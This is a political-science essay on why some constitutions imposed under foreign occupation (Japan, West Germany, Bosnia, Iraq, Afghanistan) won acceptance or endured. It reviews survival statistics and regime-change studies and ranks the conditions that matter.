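In 2008, Elkins and colleagues thought Iraq's prospects were "dim" and suggested that the constitution might have made the country less stable. Their pessimism was reasonable after two years of sectarian war. But Iraq's constitution is still in force after 21 years, while Afghanistan's lasted about seventeen and a half and fell when its foreign protectors left. In January 1946, MacArthur had told visiting Allied officials that a constitution forced on the Japanese by bayonet would last only as long as the bayonets were there. Arato, who quotes this warning, thought it applied to Iraq, but it turned out to fit Afghanistan much better.

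Money probably explains a good deal of this. Oil provides around 90 percent of the Iraqi government's revenue, and most of it passes through the federal budget, which pays the salaries of millions of people. A party that breaks with Baghdad risks losing its share. Elkins and colleagues expected oil mainly to divide Iraqis, but it has also given rival parties a reason to stay in the same government. In Afghanistan, the money at stake was foreign aid, which ended when the foreigners left.

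The losers in the two countries also had different options. Iraq's Sunni Arabs took part in the election of December 2005 and have held senior offices ever since. Some came to like the federalism they had voted against. In 2011 the provincial councils of Salahaddin and Diyala asked to become regions under the constitution to protect themselves from the Shia-led government in Baghdad, but it blocked them. The Taliban had no comparable place in the Afghan system, but they had a refuge in Pakistan and good reason to think they could outlast the Americans.

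Afghanistan's strong presidency made these problems worse, because it left even the Taliban's enemies fighting over one office. In Iraq, the parties divide the top offices among themselves, and by custom the prime minister is a Shia Arab, the president a Kurd and the speaker of parliament a Sunni Arab. The Afghan presidency does not fully explain the collapse, however. The Taliban wanted to replace the whole order, and having a prime minister in Kabul would not have satisfied them.

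Iraq's constitution has survived severe tests. American troops left at the end of 2011, and in 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, seized about a third of the country. The Iraqi army collapsed in Mosul, much as the Afghan army later did, but Sistani called on Iraqis to defend the state and tens of thousands volunteered. In 2017 about 93 percent of voters in the Kurdish region's referendum chose independence, but federal troops retook the disputed city of Kirkuk and Kurdish leaders went back to bargaining with Baghdad. In 2022 followers of the Shia cleric Moqtada al-Sadr occupied parliament and demanded a new political system. He sent them home after a night of fighting that killed about thirty people.

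These crises are fairly good evidence that Iraq's main parties prefer the existing bargain to fighting over a new one. They do not clearly show whether the constitution is self-enforcing, because American aircraft and Iranian-backed militias helped defeat the Islamic State, and the United States and Iran have both kept great influence over Iraqi politics.

### Iraqi opinion and disputes over the text

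Iraq's constitution has lasted without winning much enthusiasm. More than 75 percent of registered voters took part in the parliamentary election of December 2005, but only about 43 percent did in 2021. Officials reported 56 percent in November 2025, though they counted only people who had updated their registration. In October 2019 young people, most of them Shia, began huge protests against corruption and the division of offices by sect. Security forces and militias killed hundreds of them. The Shia had gained the most from the constitution, so opposition to the system no longer follows the divisions seen in the 2005 referendum.

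Arab Barometer polling in 2021 and 2022 found that most Iraqis still thought democracy better than the alternatives, but about seven in ten said that economies perform badly under it. The protesters' main target was the sharing of offices by sect, a custom that the constitution does not require, so some of their anger is directed at the parties more than at the text. Parliament responded to the protests by setting up a committee on constitutional amendments, but no amendment followed, just as none had followed the review promised to Sunni Arabs in 2005. Under the procedure for that review, two-thirds of the voters in any three provinces can still block a change.

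Iraqi politicians have also not carried out parts of the constitution. It provides for a second chamber of parliament, which does not exist, and for a referendum on Kirkuk by the end of 2007, which Iraq has still not held. Parliament has never passed a national law on oil and gas. In 2022 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that the Kurdish region's own oil law was unconstitutional. Kurdish leaders rejected the ruling, partly because parliament had never passed the law that the constitution requires to set up the court.

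A more recent dispute concerns Article 41, which lets Iraqis follow the rules of their own religion or sect in family matters. Women's groups have opposed it since 2005. In January 2025 parliament relied on it to pass a law allowing couples to place their marriages under religious rules instead of the 1959 civil code. Supporters called this a constitutional freedom, while opponents argued that it violated the constitution's promise of equality. Both sides appealed to the constitution, which is some sign that they accept it, but the law's opponents have particular reason to resent a clause that a few party leaders settled in a hurry in 2005.

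## What the statistical record shows about imposed constitutions

Japan, West Germany, Bosnia, Iraq and Afghanistan differ in so many ways that comparing them can support almost any explanation of why some imposed constitutions win acceptance. Political scientists have tried to address this problem by collecting many more cases. They have found that constitutions written during or just after an occupation tend to end early, but it is much harder to tell whether imposition is the reason.

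### The 42 occupation constitutions

Elkins and colleagues researched about 1,600 disputes between states that might have led to an occupation and found 107 occupations since 1816, in 59 countries. They checked whether each occupied country adopted a new constitution during the occupation or within three years of its end. Only 26 of the occupations led to one, but some led to several, for a total of 42 constitutions. The Soviet Union was the main occupier in 14 cases, the United States in nine and France in eight.

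These constitutions had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with 17 for all constitutions since 1789. Elkins's *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue*, a shorter article from the same project, puts the figure at only 5 years, excluding time under occupation. According to the longer study, half of the few constitutions that outlived the occupation were gone within two years.

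Occupiers rarely copied their own constitutions. On the measure of rights that the study also used for Japan and Iraq, occupied countries' constitutions scored −0.28 on average for similarity to the occupier's, against −0.35 for any two constitutions, a difference of less than half a standard deviation. The shorter article compares which of 112 topics each constitution covers. Occupied countries' constitutions matched the occupier's on 75 percent of topics, against 70 percent for unrelated countries. They matched the countries' own previous constitutions on 80 percent, almost the same as when countries replace a constitution without an occupation.

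Elkins suggests, however, that occupiers may get more by insisting on a few important clauses than by transplanting a whole system. Haiti's 1918 constitution, written under American occupation and probably drafted mostly by State Department lawyers, made it easier for foreigners to own land, which American investors wanted for plantations. A similarity score would hardly register a clause like that, or Japan's Article 9, so a low score is weak evidence that a country wrote its constitution freely.

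### The odds of lasting 79 years

Japan's constitution has been in force for 79 years. To see how unusual this is, suppose that every constitution has the same risk of ending each year, however old it is. If the average lifespan is *m* years, the share that survives for *t* years is:

S(*t*) = e^(−*t*/*m*)

If constitutions last 17 years on average, about 1 percent would last 79 years. At the 13-year average for occupation constitutions, about 0.2 percent would.

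These figures are probably too low. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2007) estimates that half of all constitutions are gone by age 18 but that 19 percent are still in force at 50. If constitutions faced a constant risk of ending and lasted 17 years on average, only 5 percent would reach 50. The estimates also imply an average well above 17 years, so 17 looks more like a median, the age that half of constitutions reach. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later work by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, puts the median at 19. Treating 17 and 13 as medians raises the chance of lasting 79 years to about 4 percent for all constitutions and 1.5 percent for occupation constitutions.

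I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) reports that the risk also changes with age, rising until a constitution is about 15 and then declining, much as the risk of divorce among Norwegian couples rises for six years and then falls. The risk may decline because people grow attached to an old constitution, but it would also decline if fragile constitutions simply ended first and left the sturdier ones. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), 14 of about 900 national constitutions (1.6 percent) have reached 100 years, even though most of the 900 are too recent to have done so. The constant-risk formula predicts 0.3 percent.

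Constitutions last 12.4 years on average in Latin America and 32 years in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. At the OECD average, a constitution has about an 8 percent chance of lasting 79 years. The OECD may be a fairer comparison for Japan, but Japan joined only in 1964, after its postwar order had already worked for some time.

Another problem is that people discuss Japan's constitution because it lasted. If each of the 42 occupation constitutions had a 0.2 percent chance of reaching 79 years, and all had enough time to do so, the chance that at least one would is about 9 percent. Japan is still exceptional, but its constitution's survival is less surprising than a one-in-400 event would be.

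### Who wrote the constitutions that lasted

The lifespans in the dataset are very uneven. They average about 15 years, slightly above the reported life expectancy, but the median is only 7. Ten constitutions account for 71 percent of all the years in the table. It matters who wrote these ten because anyone hoping to learn from success would study them.

| Constitution | Years in force by 2005 | Main occupier in the dataset | Who wrote it |
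|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay 1870 | 70 | Bolivia | A Paraguayan convention, under foreign occupation |
| Japan 1946 | 59 | United States | Mostly American officials |
| Italy 1947 | 58 | France | An elected Italian assembly |
| Austria 1955 | 50 | Soviet Union | Austrians, who had written it in 1920 and restored it in 1945 |
| Mexico 1867 | 50 | France | Mexicans, who had written it in 1857 and restored it after the French left |
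| Hungary 1949 | 40 | Soviet Union | Hungarian Communists, on the Soviet model |
| Poland 1952 | 40 | Soviet Union | Polish Communists, with corrections by Stalin |
| Turkey 1924 | 37 | France | Turkish nationalists who had driven out the occupiers |
| Albania 1946 | 30 | Germany | Albanian Communists who had fought the Germans |
| Bulgaria 1947 | 24 | Soviet Union | Bulgarian Communists |

The dataset counts Mexico's own constitution as an occupation constitution that lasted fifty years. Mexicans went back to it after defeating the Austrian archduke whom France had installed as emperor when it overthrew the republic. The dataset also treats France's 1946 constitution as a product of the German occupation, although an elected French assembly wrote it after the Germans had gone. Twelve of the 42 constitutions date from after the occupation ended, and Elkins acknowledges that the occupation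 may have had nothing to do with them.

The Hungarian and Polish constitutions are closer to what most people mean by imposition, but they lasted because Soviet power kept them in place, and neither survived long after that power collapsed. Japan's is the only one of the ten that an occupier largely wrote and that then endured in a democracy. The dataset therefore contains one clear example of the success that Bush and others hoped to repeat.

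West Germany is missing from the dataset. Elkins and colleagues do not explain why, but they include only countries that were independent before they were occupied, and West Germany became a state only in 1949. That is probably the reason, because the dataset also omits East Germany, South Korea and Cuba, none of which had been independent before its occupation began. Cuba is the paper's main example of how an occupation constitution can go wrong, so its absence is awkward. The dataset also leaves out multilateral operations, which is probably why it omits Bosnia, where outsiders dictated more of the constitution's text than in almost any country it includes.

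Some of the coding looks wrong. The table lists Bolivia as Paraguay's occupier, but the occupiers were Brazil and Argentina, which had defeated Paraguay in a war Bolivia took no part in. It has France occupying Turkey until 1945, but Allied troops left Istanbul in 1923. It also names France as Italy's main occupier in the Second World War, although the Americans and British led the Allied campaign there. Such errors matter most for the similarity scores, which may compare some constitutions with the wrong country's. The shorter article seems to use a different list, since it mentions Germany's constitution of 1919 and Lithuania's of 1938 and counts fourteen American cases instead of nine, though its total is also 42.

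The finding about what happens once the occupiers leave is also weaker than it sounds. The table lists 26 constitutions as in force for some years after the occupation, and only eight of them lasted two years or less. One of the eight is Iraq's 2005 constitution, which was only a year old when the data ended and is now 21. Among constitutions adopted by the year the occupation ended, six of fifteen lasted no more than two years, which is still a poor record but less than half.

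The lifespans are therefore reasonable evidence that constitutions change quickly in recently occupied countries, but they don't tell us much about imposition, because the dataset mixes constitutions dictated by foreigners with constitutions written by people who had just driven foreigners out.

### Whether occupation is the cause

Occupied countries tend to differ from others even before the occupation begins, which creates a selection effect. Many have just lost a war, and some were unstable or divided before it started, so they might have gone through several constitutions even without an occupation. There is a second selection effect because only a quarter of occupations produced a new constitution. Occupiers may write one mainly where the old order has collapsed, which would make the record of imposed constitutions look worse, or where they expect to succeed, which would make it look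 better.

In their lifespan paper, Elkins and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a survival model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the yearly risk that a constitution will end. Ethnic division nearly doubled the risk in the most divided countries. A coup more than doubled it, and defeat in war raised it by about half. After controlling for these and other factors, they found that foreign occupation at the time of drafting multiplied the risk by 1.04, which is almost no effect. In a later review, *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009) likewise report that the shorter life of occupation constitutions disappears after controlling for other factors.

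This usefully corrects the idea that foreign involvement is itself fatal. But the estimate is so imprecise that the real effect could plausibly be anything from a risk about 40 percent lower to one about 70 percent higher. The dataset also counts many constitutions as imposed that were not, which makes an effect of imposition harder to find.

The model may also understate the damage because it holds the amendment rules constant. In the same study, a constitution that was fairly easy to amend had a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 percent for one that was fairly hard to amend. If occupiers tend to leave rigid constitutions behind, rigidity is one way occupation shortens their lives, and a model that controls for it will make occupation look harmless. Japan's constitution is an exception, since it is hard to amend and has lasted anyway. It has also lasted despite being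 unusually short, whereas longer constitutions in the study lasted slightly longer, which surprised the authors.

### Cuba and the Platt Amendment

Foreign involvement can do harm that would not show up in these statistics. The American right to intervene in Cuba came from the Platt Amendment, which Congress attached to an army spending bill in 1901, while American troops still occupied the island. The Americans would not leave until Cuba's constitutional convention accepted the amendment's terms, which it did by a narrow vote.

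The arrangement failed within a few years. In 1905 President Tomás Estrada Palma won re-election in a vote that his Liberal opponents boycotted as rigged, and in August 1906 they rebelled. The rebels hoped that the United States would order new elections, while Estrada Palma asked it for troops. American envoys proposed a compromise, but he resigned rather than accept it, and the United States governed Cuba until 1909. It kept its right to intervene until 1934.

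A made-up example shows why a right like this can discourage compromise. Suppose two factions can share power and get 5 points each, or fight for all 10. Each side loses 4 points in a civil war, so with even odds a faction can expect only 1 point from fighting, and both would rather share. Now suppose an outside power will step in early and choose a winner, so that each side loses only 1 point by fighting. With even odds, each faction can expect 4 points, so sharing is still slightly better. But a faction that believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning the outsider's support expects 6 points and will refuse to share. Both factions can believe they have that chance, although at least one must be wrong.

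A standing right to intervene can therefore make a crisis less risky for factions and reward them for courting the outsider. The Allies had a similar power in West Germany until 1955 but never used it. German politicians were afraid of looking like collaborators, whereas Cuban politicians had seen less reason to be embarrassed about courting the United States.

### Studies of regime change

Related studies examine whether countries become more democratic after a foreign power intervenes or replaces their government. Usefully, they include cases in which the occupier left no constitution behind.

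In *Intervention and Democracy* (2006), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs studied military interventions since the Second World War and found that they brought little improvement in democracy and often a decline. They argue that this happens because a president who sends troops abroad has to satisfy voters at home, who care more about security or trade than about the target country's institutions. A friendly dictator can deliver the cooperation he promises, but an elected government has to satisfy its own voters, who may want the opposite.

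In an earlier essay, the two counted more than 35 American interventions in developing countries since 1945 and found that only one, in Colombia, led to a stable, full democracy within ten years. This is weaker evidence against imposition than it seems, because the count covered only developing countries and so left out Japan and West Germany. It also included operations that were never meant to rebuild a government, such as American support for Colombia's fight against drug traffickers.

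In *Against All Odds?* (2008), Andrew Enterline and Michael Greig examined 43 democracies from 1800 to 1994 that outsiders had set up. They found that the democracies' survival was far from assured and depended heavily on social and economic conditions in the country. Because the sample includes only cases in which a democracy was set up, it cannot show how often attempts to impose one fail at the start.

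In *Forced to Be Free?*, Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten (2013) dealt with selection more directly by comparing seventy cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century with similar countries where no outsider had replaced the government. On average, regime change did not make a country more democratic. Removing a leader achieved little, and sponsoring elections and new institutions helped only in countries that were already fairly rich, were not deeply divided, and had some experience of representative government.

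This result best explains the whole record, including why the average effect is close to zero although a few cases went very well. It also suggests that Japan and West Germany succeeded partly because they were unusual targets. But there are few successes, and the favorable conditions tend to occur together, so we cannot tell from the statistics which condition matters most.

*Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2021) has since extended the data to the past two centuries and finds that imposed regime change makes both civil war and the violent removal of the new leader more likely. Sometimes the defeated army dissolves and its soldiers become insurgents. The new leader also has to please a foreign patron and a domestic public, who usually want different things. Japan's leaders largely avoided this problem because the public liked most of what the occupier wanted.

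### Whether public participation helps

If imposed constitutions suffer because the public had no part in making them, constitutions made with wide participation should do better. The evidence that they do is mixed.

In the lifespan study, approval by referendum or by an elected convention was associated with longer-lasting constitutions in democracies but shorter-lived ones in dictatorships, where such votes are often for show. Ginsburg and colleagues also find that constitutions approved by referendum contain more rights of almost every kind. But they warn that the process may not have caused this, because politicians who have already agreed to create a democracy are more likely both to hold an open process and to include more rights.

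Jennifer Widner's research on violence has the same problem. Where voters had elected the main body that debated the constitution, violence was lower five years later in about 42 percent of cases and roughly unchanged in 35 percent. Where the executive had appointed the body, violence was lower in only 24 percent and roughly unchanged in 36 percent. Governments may find it easier to hold elections for an assembly when a conflict is already dying down.

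Devra Moehler's study of Uganda comes closer to testing whether participation changes people's minds. Uganda consulted the public extensively before adopting its 1995 constitution, and Moehler compared citizens who took part with those who did not. The participants were no more likely to support the constitution. Support depended more on people's views of the ruling movement and on what local leaders thought. But participation did seem to make citizens more attached to democratic principles and more likely to keep watch on the government, which should help make a constitution self-enforcing even if it does not make people like it.

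Thailand's 1997 constitution was also written with broad public participation, and it temporarily barred its drafters from running for office so that they would not write rules to suit themselves. The army overthrew it in 2006 without much public resistance. Japan's constitution had far less public involvement, and Ginsburg and colleagues treat its long life as an anomaly. The Americans wrote their draft in a single week, but the whole process took eight months, compared with a median of ten in a sample of 148 constitutions.

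When the public takes part also matters. The political theorist Jon Elster recommends a process shaped like an hourglass, with public hearings at the start, private drafting in the middle, and public approval at the end. Privacy lets negotiators make concessions without performing for their supporters. Spain's 1978 process came close to this model. Iraq's 2005 process included private bargaining and a referendum, but Sunni Arabs had almost no part in the opening stage.

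## Which conditions separate the accepted cases from the others

The histories above suggest nine conditions that might explain why the Japanese and West Germans came to accept their constitutions while most later attempts did worse. The entries in this table are judgments, and some are disputable. For instance, Law would give the Japanese more credit for their own constitution.

| Condition | Japan | West Germany | Bosnia | Iraq | Afghanistan | Imposer's control |
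|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome* | *Accepted* | *Accepted* | *Lasted without full acceptance* | *Lasted with little enthusiasm* | *Collapsed in 2021* | |
| Old regime totally defeated and discredited | Defeated, but the emperor stayed | Yes | No, the wartime parties kept power | Defeated, but insurgents fought on | Driven out, then regrouped | Finds it |
| Working state and constitutional experience | Yes | Yes | Some, but war had split the state | A working state until 2003, little experience | Little of either | Finds it |
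| Outside threat that made the imposer an ally | Yes | Yes | For many Bosniaks, not for most Serbs | Only briefly, against the Islamic State | No, the main threat was internal | Finds it |
| Time for a new generation | 79 years | 77 years | Almost 31 years | 21 years | 17 years | Finds it |
| Rising prosperity | Yes, mostly after the occupation | Yes | Recovery from a very low base | Oil income, with much corruption | Growth that depended on aid | Can influence it |
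| Rivals with something to lose | Yes | Yes | Leaders value their vetoes | Not Sunni Arabs at first, most parties later | Not the Taliban | Can influence it |
| Local hands in the drafting | Limited | Yes | Almost none | Yes, but few Sunni Arabs | Yes, without the Taliban | Can choose it |
| Real handover of power | 1952 | 1955 | Incomplete | In stages, 2004 to 2011 | Formal, with continued dependence | Can choose it |
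| Text amended or reinterpreted | Reinterpreted | Amended often | Amended once | Never amended, parts ignored | Never amended, leaders made deals outside it | Can choose it |

### Conditions an imposer finds

A destructive defeat may help because it leaves people needing the occupier. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, examined 24 completed occupations since the Napoleonic Wars. Occupations succeeded in five of the seven cases where people wanted help rebuilding and failed in eleven of the thirteen where they did not. He contrasts Japan with southern Korea, which the United States occupied at the same time. Korea had suffered relatively little war damage, and Koreans, who had just escaped Japanese rule, wanted independence rather than another occupation.

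Edelstein counts an occupation as a success if it secured the occupier's interests at a reasonable cost, so his figures are only indirect evidence about constitutions. It is also hard to judge whether the occupied population wanted help, because knowing how the occupation turned out can sway the judgment.

Defeat had different results at different times, even in Germany. American soldiers who entered the Rhineland after the First World War expected hatred and found almost none. But the Allies disagreed about the purpose of the occupation, ended it early and gained little lasting security from it.

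Japan also complicates the idea that the old regime must be discredited. *Democratization and the Evasion of War Responsibility* (Swann 1999) describes how MacArthur shielded the emperor from war-crimes investigation and warned Washington that trying him might require a million troops. MacArthur's headquarters had never seriously tested that claim. Within a few years of the occupation, men the Allies had held as suspected war criminals were back in high office, including as prime minister.

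West Germany also took back many former Nazi officials. In both countries the old regime's program was finished, but people who had served it could still have careers. In Iraq, however, the Americans dissolved the army and barred senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs, which gave armed and experienced men a reason to fight the new order. Complete defeat probably helps most when the losers can accept the terms that follow.

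The case for a working state is stronger. Existing officials can carry out new rules, and people who have used elections and courts before know how they work. Katz thinks constitutional government almost always comes out of a long domestic struggle, so he doubts that one country can give it to another. Japan had been through part of that struggle, and Elkins and colleagues note that democracy flourished there briefly in the 1920s. Germans had lived under the Weimar Republic.

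A working state seems close to necessary for acceptance, but it clearly isn't enough. Weimar had an experienced civil service and an industrial economy and still fell to Hitler, and East Germany inherited much the same tradition as West Germany without the same result. An occupier can also destroy the state it finds, as the Americans partly did in Iraq.

An outside threat gives people a reason to put up with an occupier that protects them, and it gives the occupier a reason to stay and spend money. In seven of the twenty-four occupations Edelstein studied, occupier and occupied agreed on an external threat. Six of these succeeded and one, South Korea, had mixed results. Only one of the other seventeen succeeded.

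John McCloy, who led the American administration in West Germany from 1949, remembered that in Berlin, close to the Soviet threat, "we could do no wrong". Elsewhere in the American zone, people were more likely to criticize. The comparison is useful because the occupier and the nationality of the occupied were the same in both places. A perceived threat can have this effect even if it isn't real. Yoshida later thanked MacArthur for keeping Soviet troops out of northern Japan, though Edelstein notes that Stalin had probably already given up on Japan.

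However, all seven of these occupations date from the end of the Second World War, so the figures may reflect something else about that period. Fear of the Soviet Union is also a better explanation for why people tolerated American troops than for why they accepted a constitution. In Japan that fear even put pressure on Article 9, because Washington soon wanted the Japanese to rearm. In Bosnia and Iraq people mainly feared one another, and an outsider that protected one group could look like an enemy to another.

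Time seems to matter only when the government is good. In *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (2025), Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues used surveys from more than 110 countries to compare people of different ages within the same country. Those who had lived under democracy for longer supported it more, but almost all of this effect came from democracies that had delivered economic growth, peace, public services and control of corruption.

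The study measured support for democracy, not for particular constitutions, but its findings fit these cases well. West Germans came to support their institutions only gradually, but by the mid-1960s nearly all of them considered democracy the best form of government. Bosnians have lived under their constitution for about twice as long and still do not fully accept it. Many of the young Iraqis who protested in 2019 wanted to get rid of their political system even though they could hardly remember any other. People who are badly governed under a constitution are therefore unlikely to accept it just because time passes.

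### Conditions an imposer can influence

Prosperity gives people a reason to support whatever order they live under. *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins 2003), a summary of a RAND study, calls it a "legitimizer" that can come after political reform. It did so in Japan, where income per person was still only 80 percent of its 1939 level in 1952, when the occupation ended and the constitution was five years old. The boom came later, helped by American spending on the Korean War. German income per person rose much faster, from 75 percent of its prewar level in 1946 to 175 percent in 1953.

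Bosnia is the main evidence against the idea that economic recovery leads people to accept an imposed constitution. Its income per person fell to about a third of the prewar level, then recovered to nearly 90 percent of it by 2002 with heavy foreign aid. That recovery was proportionally larger than Japan's in its first seven years, but it didn't reconcile Bosnians to their constitution. They may have credited foreign donors, or the ethnic parties that handed out jobs. Prosperity seems to help only if people connect it with the political system. An imposer can provide aid and open its markets, but it can't count on a nearby war to bring in factory orders, as the Korean War did for Japan.

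The condition of shared stakes, meaning that every powerful group would lose something by reopening the bargain, fits all five countries fairly well. In Japan, the right kept the throne and the left kept Article 9. In West Germany, both large parties got part of what they wanted. In Afghanistan, the Taliban had nothing to lose, and the constitution did not survive their return to power.

The explanation is circular if it infers from a constitution's survival that its rivals must have had something to lose. Looking at what each group had before the constitution was tested avoids this. In Iraq, some Sunni Arabs began to use the constitution to defend themselves only after they had gained offices and budgets, which makes the explanation more convincing.

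However, stakes better explain why a constitution endures than why people accept it. Bosnian leaders' strong interest in keeping their vetoes protects the constitution from replacement but doesn't make it more accepted. An imposer can add to the stakes by leaving a rival something it values, as MacArthur did by keeping the emperor. But it has little control over how strong each side will be after it leaves. The Japanese left, for example, could protect Article 9 only because enough people kept voting Socialist.

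### Conditions an imposer can choose

Local drafters can be expected to help a constitution gain acceptance, because they know what their country will tolerate and have a personal reason to defend the result. West Germany and Bosnia both support this idea, since Germans drafted the Basic Law, which was accepted, while foreigners largely drafted Bosnia's constitution, which is still contested. Japan is a serious exception, because its constitution was accepted even though Americans drafted most of it. Iraqis and Afghans had a larger part in writing their constitutions than the Japanese did, yet those constitutions did not gain the same acceptance.

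Lummis (2018), in *We, the Japanese People*, describes the Japanese constitution as a seizure of power from the old rulers by a short-lived alliance between the occupiers and part of the Japanese people. If he is right, whom the outsiders side with matters more than who writes the text. In Japan they sided with what was probably a majority against a cabinet that no longer had an army, whereas in Iraq they sided with the Shia and Kurdish parties against a minority that could still fight. This explanation fits the five cases better than the number of local drafters does.

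A credible promise to hand over power gives people a reason to cooperate now, because they expect to govern themselves soon. It also forces rival parties to deal with each other, since the occupier won't be there to overrule the winner. Edelstein thinks fixed deadlines are a poor way to make that promise. An occupier in full control can ignore its deadline, and if people do believe in the date, the occupier's opponents can wait for it to leave. The NATO-led force that entered Bosnia in 1995 was supposed to leave after twelve months, which encouraged the former enemies to prepare for another war.

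He prefers a gradual handover that depends on cooperation. The Allies did this in Italy from 1943, returning territory to Italian control as the front moved north. West Germany also regained its powers in steps. The method can fail, as it did in Bosnia, where the foreign supervisors attached conditions that local parties could block. Even a real handover may not win people over. Iraqis regained control of their government, but many came to despise it. Even in Japan, where the handover worked, the Americans kept Okinawa under military rule until 1972.

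A constitution that people can change lets them fix what they dislike without throwing out the rest. The Germans did this by amendment and the Japanese by interpretation, so neither method was essential. Bosnia's constitution has changed little, which seems to support the idea that being changeable matters. But the cause may run the other way, because groups that already agree on the basics find it easier to amend. Bosnia's formal amendment rule is no stricter than Germany's, and it is so hard to use because the parties disagree. Iraqi politicians have also adapted their constitution, by leaving parts of it unused, but this has probably helped it last more than it has improved its reputation.

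### What five cases can establish

Nine conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 512 ways. The table covers only five countries, and the two successes, Japan and West Germany, are alike in most respects. Any condition that these two share and the other three lack could have caused the difference.

The cases are more useful for ruling conditions out. Japan's constitution won acceptance although its authors were mostly foreign and it has never been formally amended, so acceptance requires neither mainly local authorship nor formal amendment. It also didn't matter much whether the occupier governed through local officials, as in Japan, or directly, as in the American zone of Germany. Economic recovery was not enough to win acceptance in Bosnia, and local drafting was not enough in Iraq or Afghanistan.

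That still leaves several conditions that Japan and West Germany shared, many of them shaped in part by the Cold War. Edelstein describes how the United States first planned to limit industry in both countries, then changed course when it wanted them as allies against the Soviet Union. The Soviet threat also shaped West Germany's return to sovereignty, which came with NATO membership, and the Korean War, which boosted Japan's growth. Because threat, prosperity and the return of sovereignty arrived together, these two cases cannot show how much each mattered on its own.

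Another problem is that people study Japan and West Germany because they succeeded. It would be better to start with countries that met the same conditions and see what became of them. South Korea had an outside threat, an American occupation and a handover in 1948, but its army seized power in 1961. Italy and Austria did well under similar conditions, but they had elected assemblies or an older constitution of their own, so their success provides little evidence about imposition.

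### Internal conditions or the occupier's effort

Some scholars think the outcome depends mostly on the country itself. *Why Nation Building Is a Known Unknowable* argues that the United States did best in Germany and Japan, where it relied on existing officials and institutions and did the least itself, and worst in places such as Somalia and Haiti, where it had the most to do. Elkins and colleagues likewise conclude that the key variables lie in the society, not with the constitutional planner.

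The best evidence for this view is Downes and Monten's finding that new institutions took hold only where wealth, unity and democratic experience already favored them. A summary of their work, International Security's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, adds that democracies did no better than dictatorships at producing democracy abroad, and that the United States did no better than other democracies. If the imposer's intentions were decisive, one would expect their results to differ. But these categories are broad enough that American regime change includes both the 1953 coup in Iran and the occupation of Japan.

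Dobbins, on the other side, concedes that a country's wealth and unity make nation-building easier, but argues that time, troops and money matter most among the things an intervening power can control. In his best comparison, Kosovo received 25 times as much money and 50 times as many troops per person as Afghanistan in the early years, and it made more progress. Both places had bitter ethnic divisions, so unity can't explain the difference.

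Japan doesn't fit this argument well. It received less aid per person than Haiti and about as much as Afghanistan. In their first two years, Bosnia received $4.5 billion and Japan $4.1 billion in 2001 dollars, though Japan had about twenty times as many people. The United States later raised its force in Afghanistan to about 100,000 troops, but the Afghan constitution still didn't survive. Dobbins could reply that the early years matter most, and Afghanistan was neglected in its early years. But effort depends partly on local conditions. Edelstein points out that great powers commit themselves when their own security is at stake and the occupation seems to be making progress.

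Divided Germany is better evidence that the imposer matters. The occupiers built different systems in East and West, and only the western one won lasting support. Conditions inside Germany in 1945 can't explain that difference, because East and West Germans started from much the same position.

Both views can be right if good design works mainly in favorable places. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a well-designed settlement raises the chance of acceptance from 30 to 80 percent in a favorable country, but only from 5 to 10 percent in an unfavorable one. If nine out of ten imposed settlements happen in unfavorable countries, the average gain is:

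0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 percentage points

Someone who studied all the cases would find that design makes only a modest difference, while someone who studied only Germany would find an enormous one. The mix of countries in this example is realistic in one respect, since weak and poor states are both the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards, according to International Security, which calls this a paradox.

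### Ranking the conditions

The evidence that each condition helps an imposed constitution win acceptance, from strongest to weakest, looks roughly like this:

1. **A working state and constitutional experience.** This has the broadest support, because Downes and Monten compared their cases with similar countries that had no regime change.
2. **Rising prosperity.** German opinion polls and the 110-country study both support it, if prosperity comes with decent government.
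3. **Rivals with something to lose.** The evidence is very good for endurance but thinner for acceptance.
4. **A real handover of power.** Both successes had one, and Cuba and Bosnia show the harm that a lasting right to intervene can do.
5. **An outside threat.** The numbers are striking, but they come from a single period.
6. **Total defeat of the old regime.** It probably buys the occupier time, but the Rhineland shows how easily that time can be wasted.
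7. **A text that people can amend or reinterpret.** It is hard to tell whether this produces agreement or results from it.
8. **Time for a new generation.** It seems to do little by itself.
9. **Local hands in the drafting.** Japan succeeded with little of this, and Iraq and Afghanistan had more.

An imposer has the least control over the conditions ranked near the top. Of those it can choose freely, only the handover ranks in the upper half. This may be partly because researchers can measure national income much more easily than the quality of a drafting process. Local drafting ranks last because the evidence for it is weak, and a better study of who took part, and on whose behalf, could raise its rank.

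## Whether later acceptance made the imposition legitimate

The conditions above help explain why the Japanese and West Germans came to accept their constitutions. But these conditions don't show that the Allies were entitled to impose anything, because people can accept a constitution that nobody had a right to impose on them.

Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether the Allies acted permissibly in the 1940s, whether the two constitutions are morally legitimate today, and whether anyone may impose a constitution this way again. A good answer to one may not be a good answer to the others.

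### Forfeiting self-rule through aggression

One defense of the Allies treats the loss of self-government as a consequence of starting the war:

1. A state that wages aggressive war or commits mass murder can lose part of its claim to govern itself.
2. Nazi Germany and imperial Japan did these things.
3. The Allies took away no more self-government than the two countries had lost.
4. So the Allies did not wrong the Germans or the Japanese by remaking their political systems.

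The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), accepts a version of this argument for Germany but rejects it for Japan. He thinks a just war should normally stop once the aggressor has lost and the victims have some security against another attack. He permits conquest and political reconstruction only against an enemy like Nazism, which set out to destroy whole peoples. Because the Germans had not overthrown Hitler themselves, the Allies could treat their political liberty as "temporarily forfeit" until a new regime was in place. He considers Japan's military expansion more ordinary, so he thinks the United States should have tried to negotiate with Japan's rulers and left how they governed at home to the Japanese.

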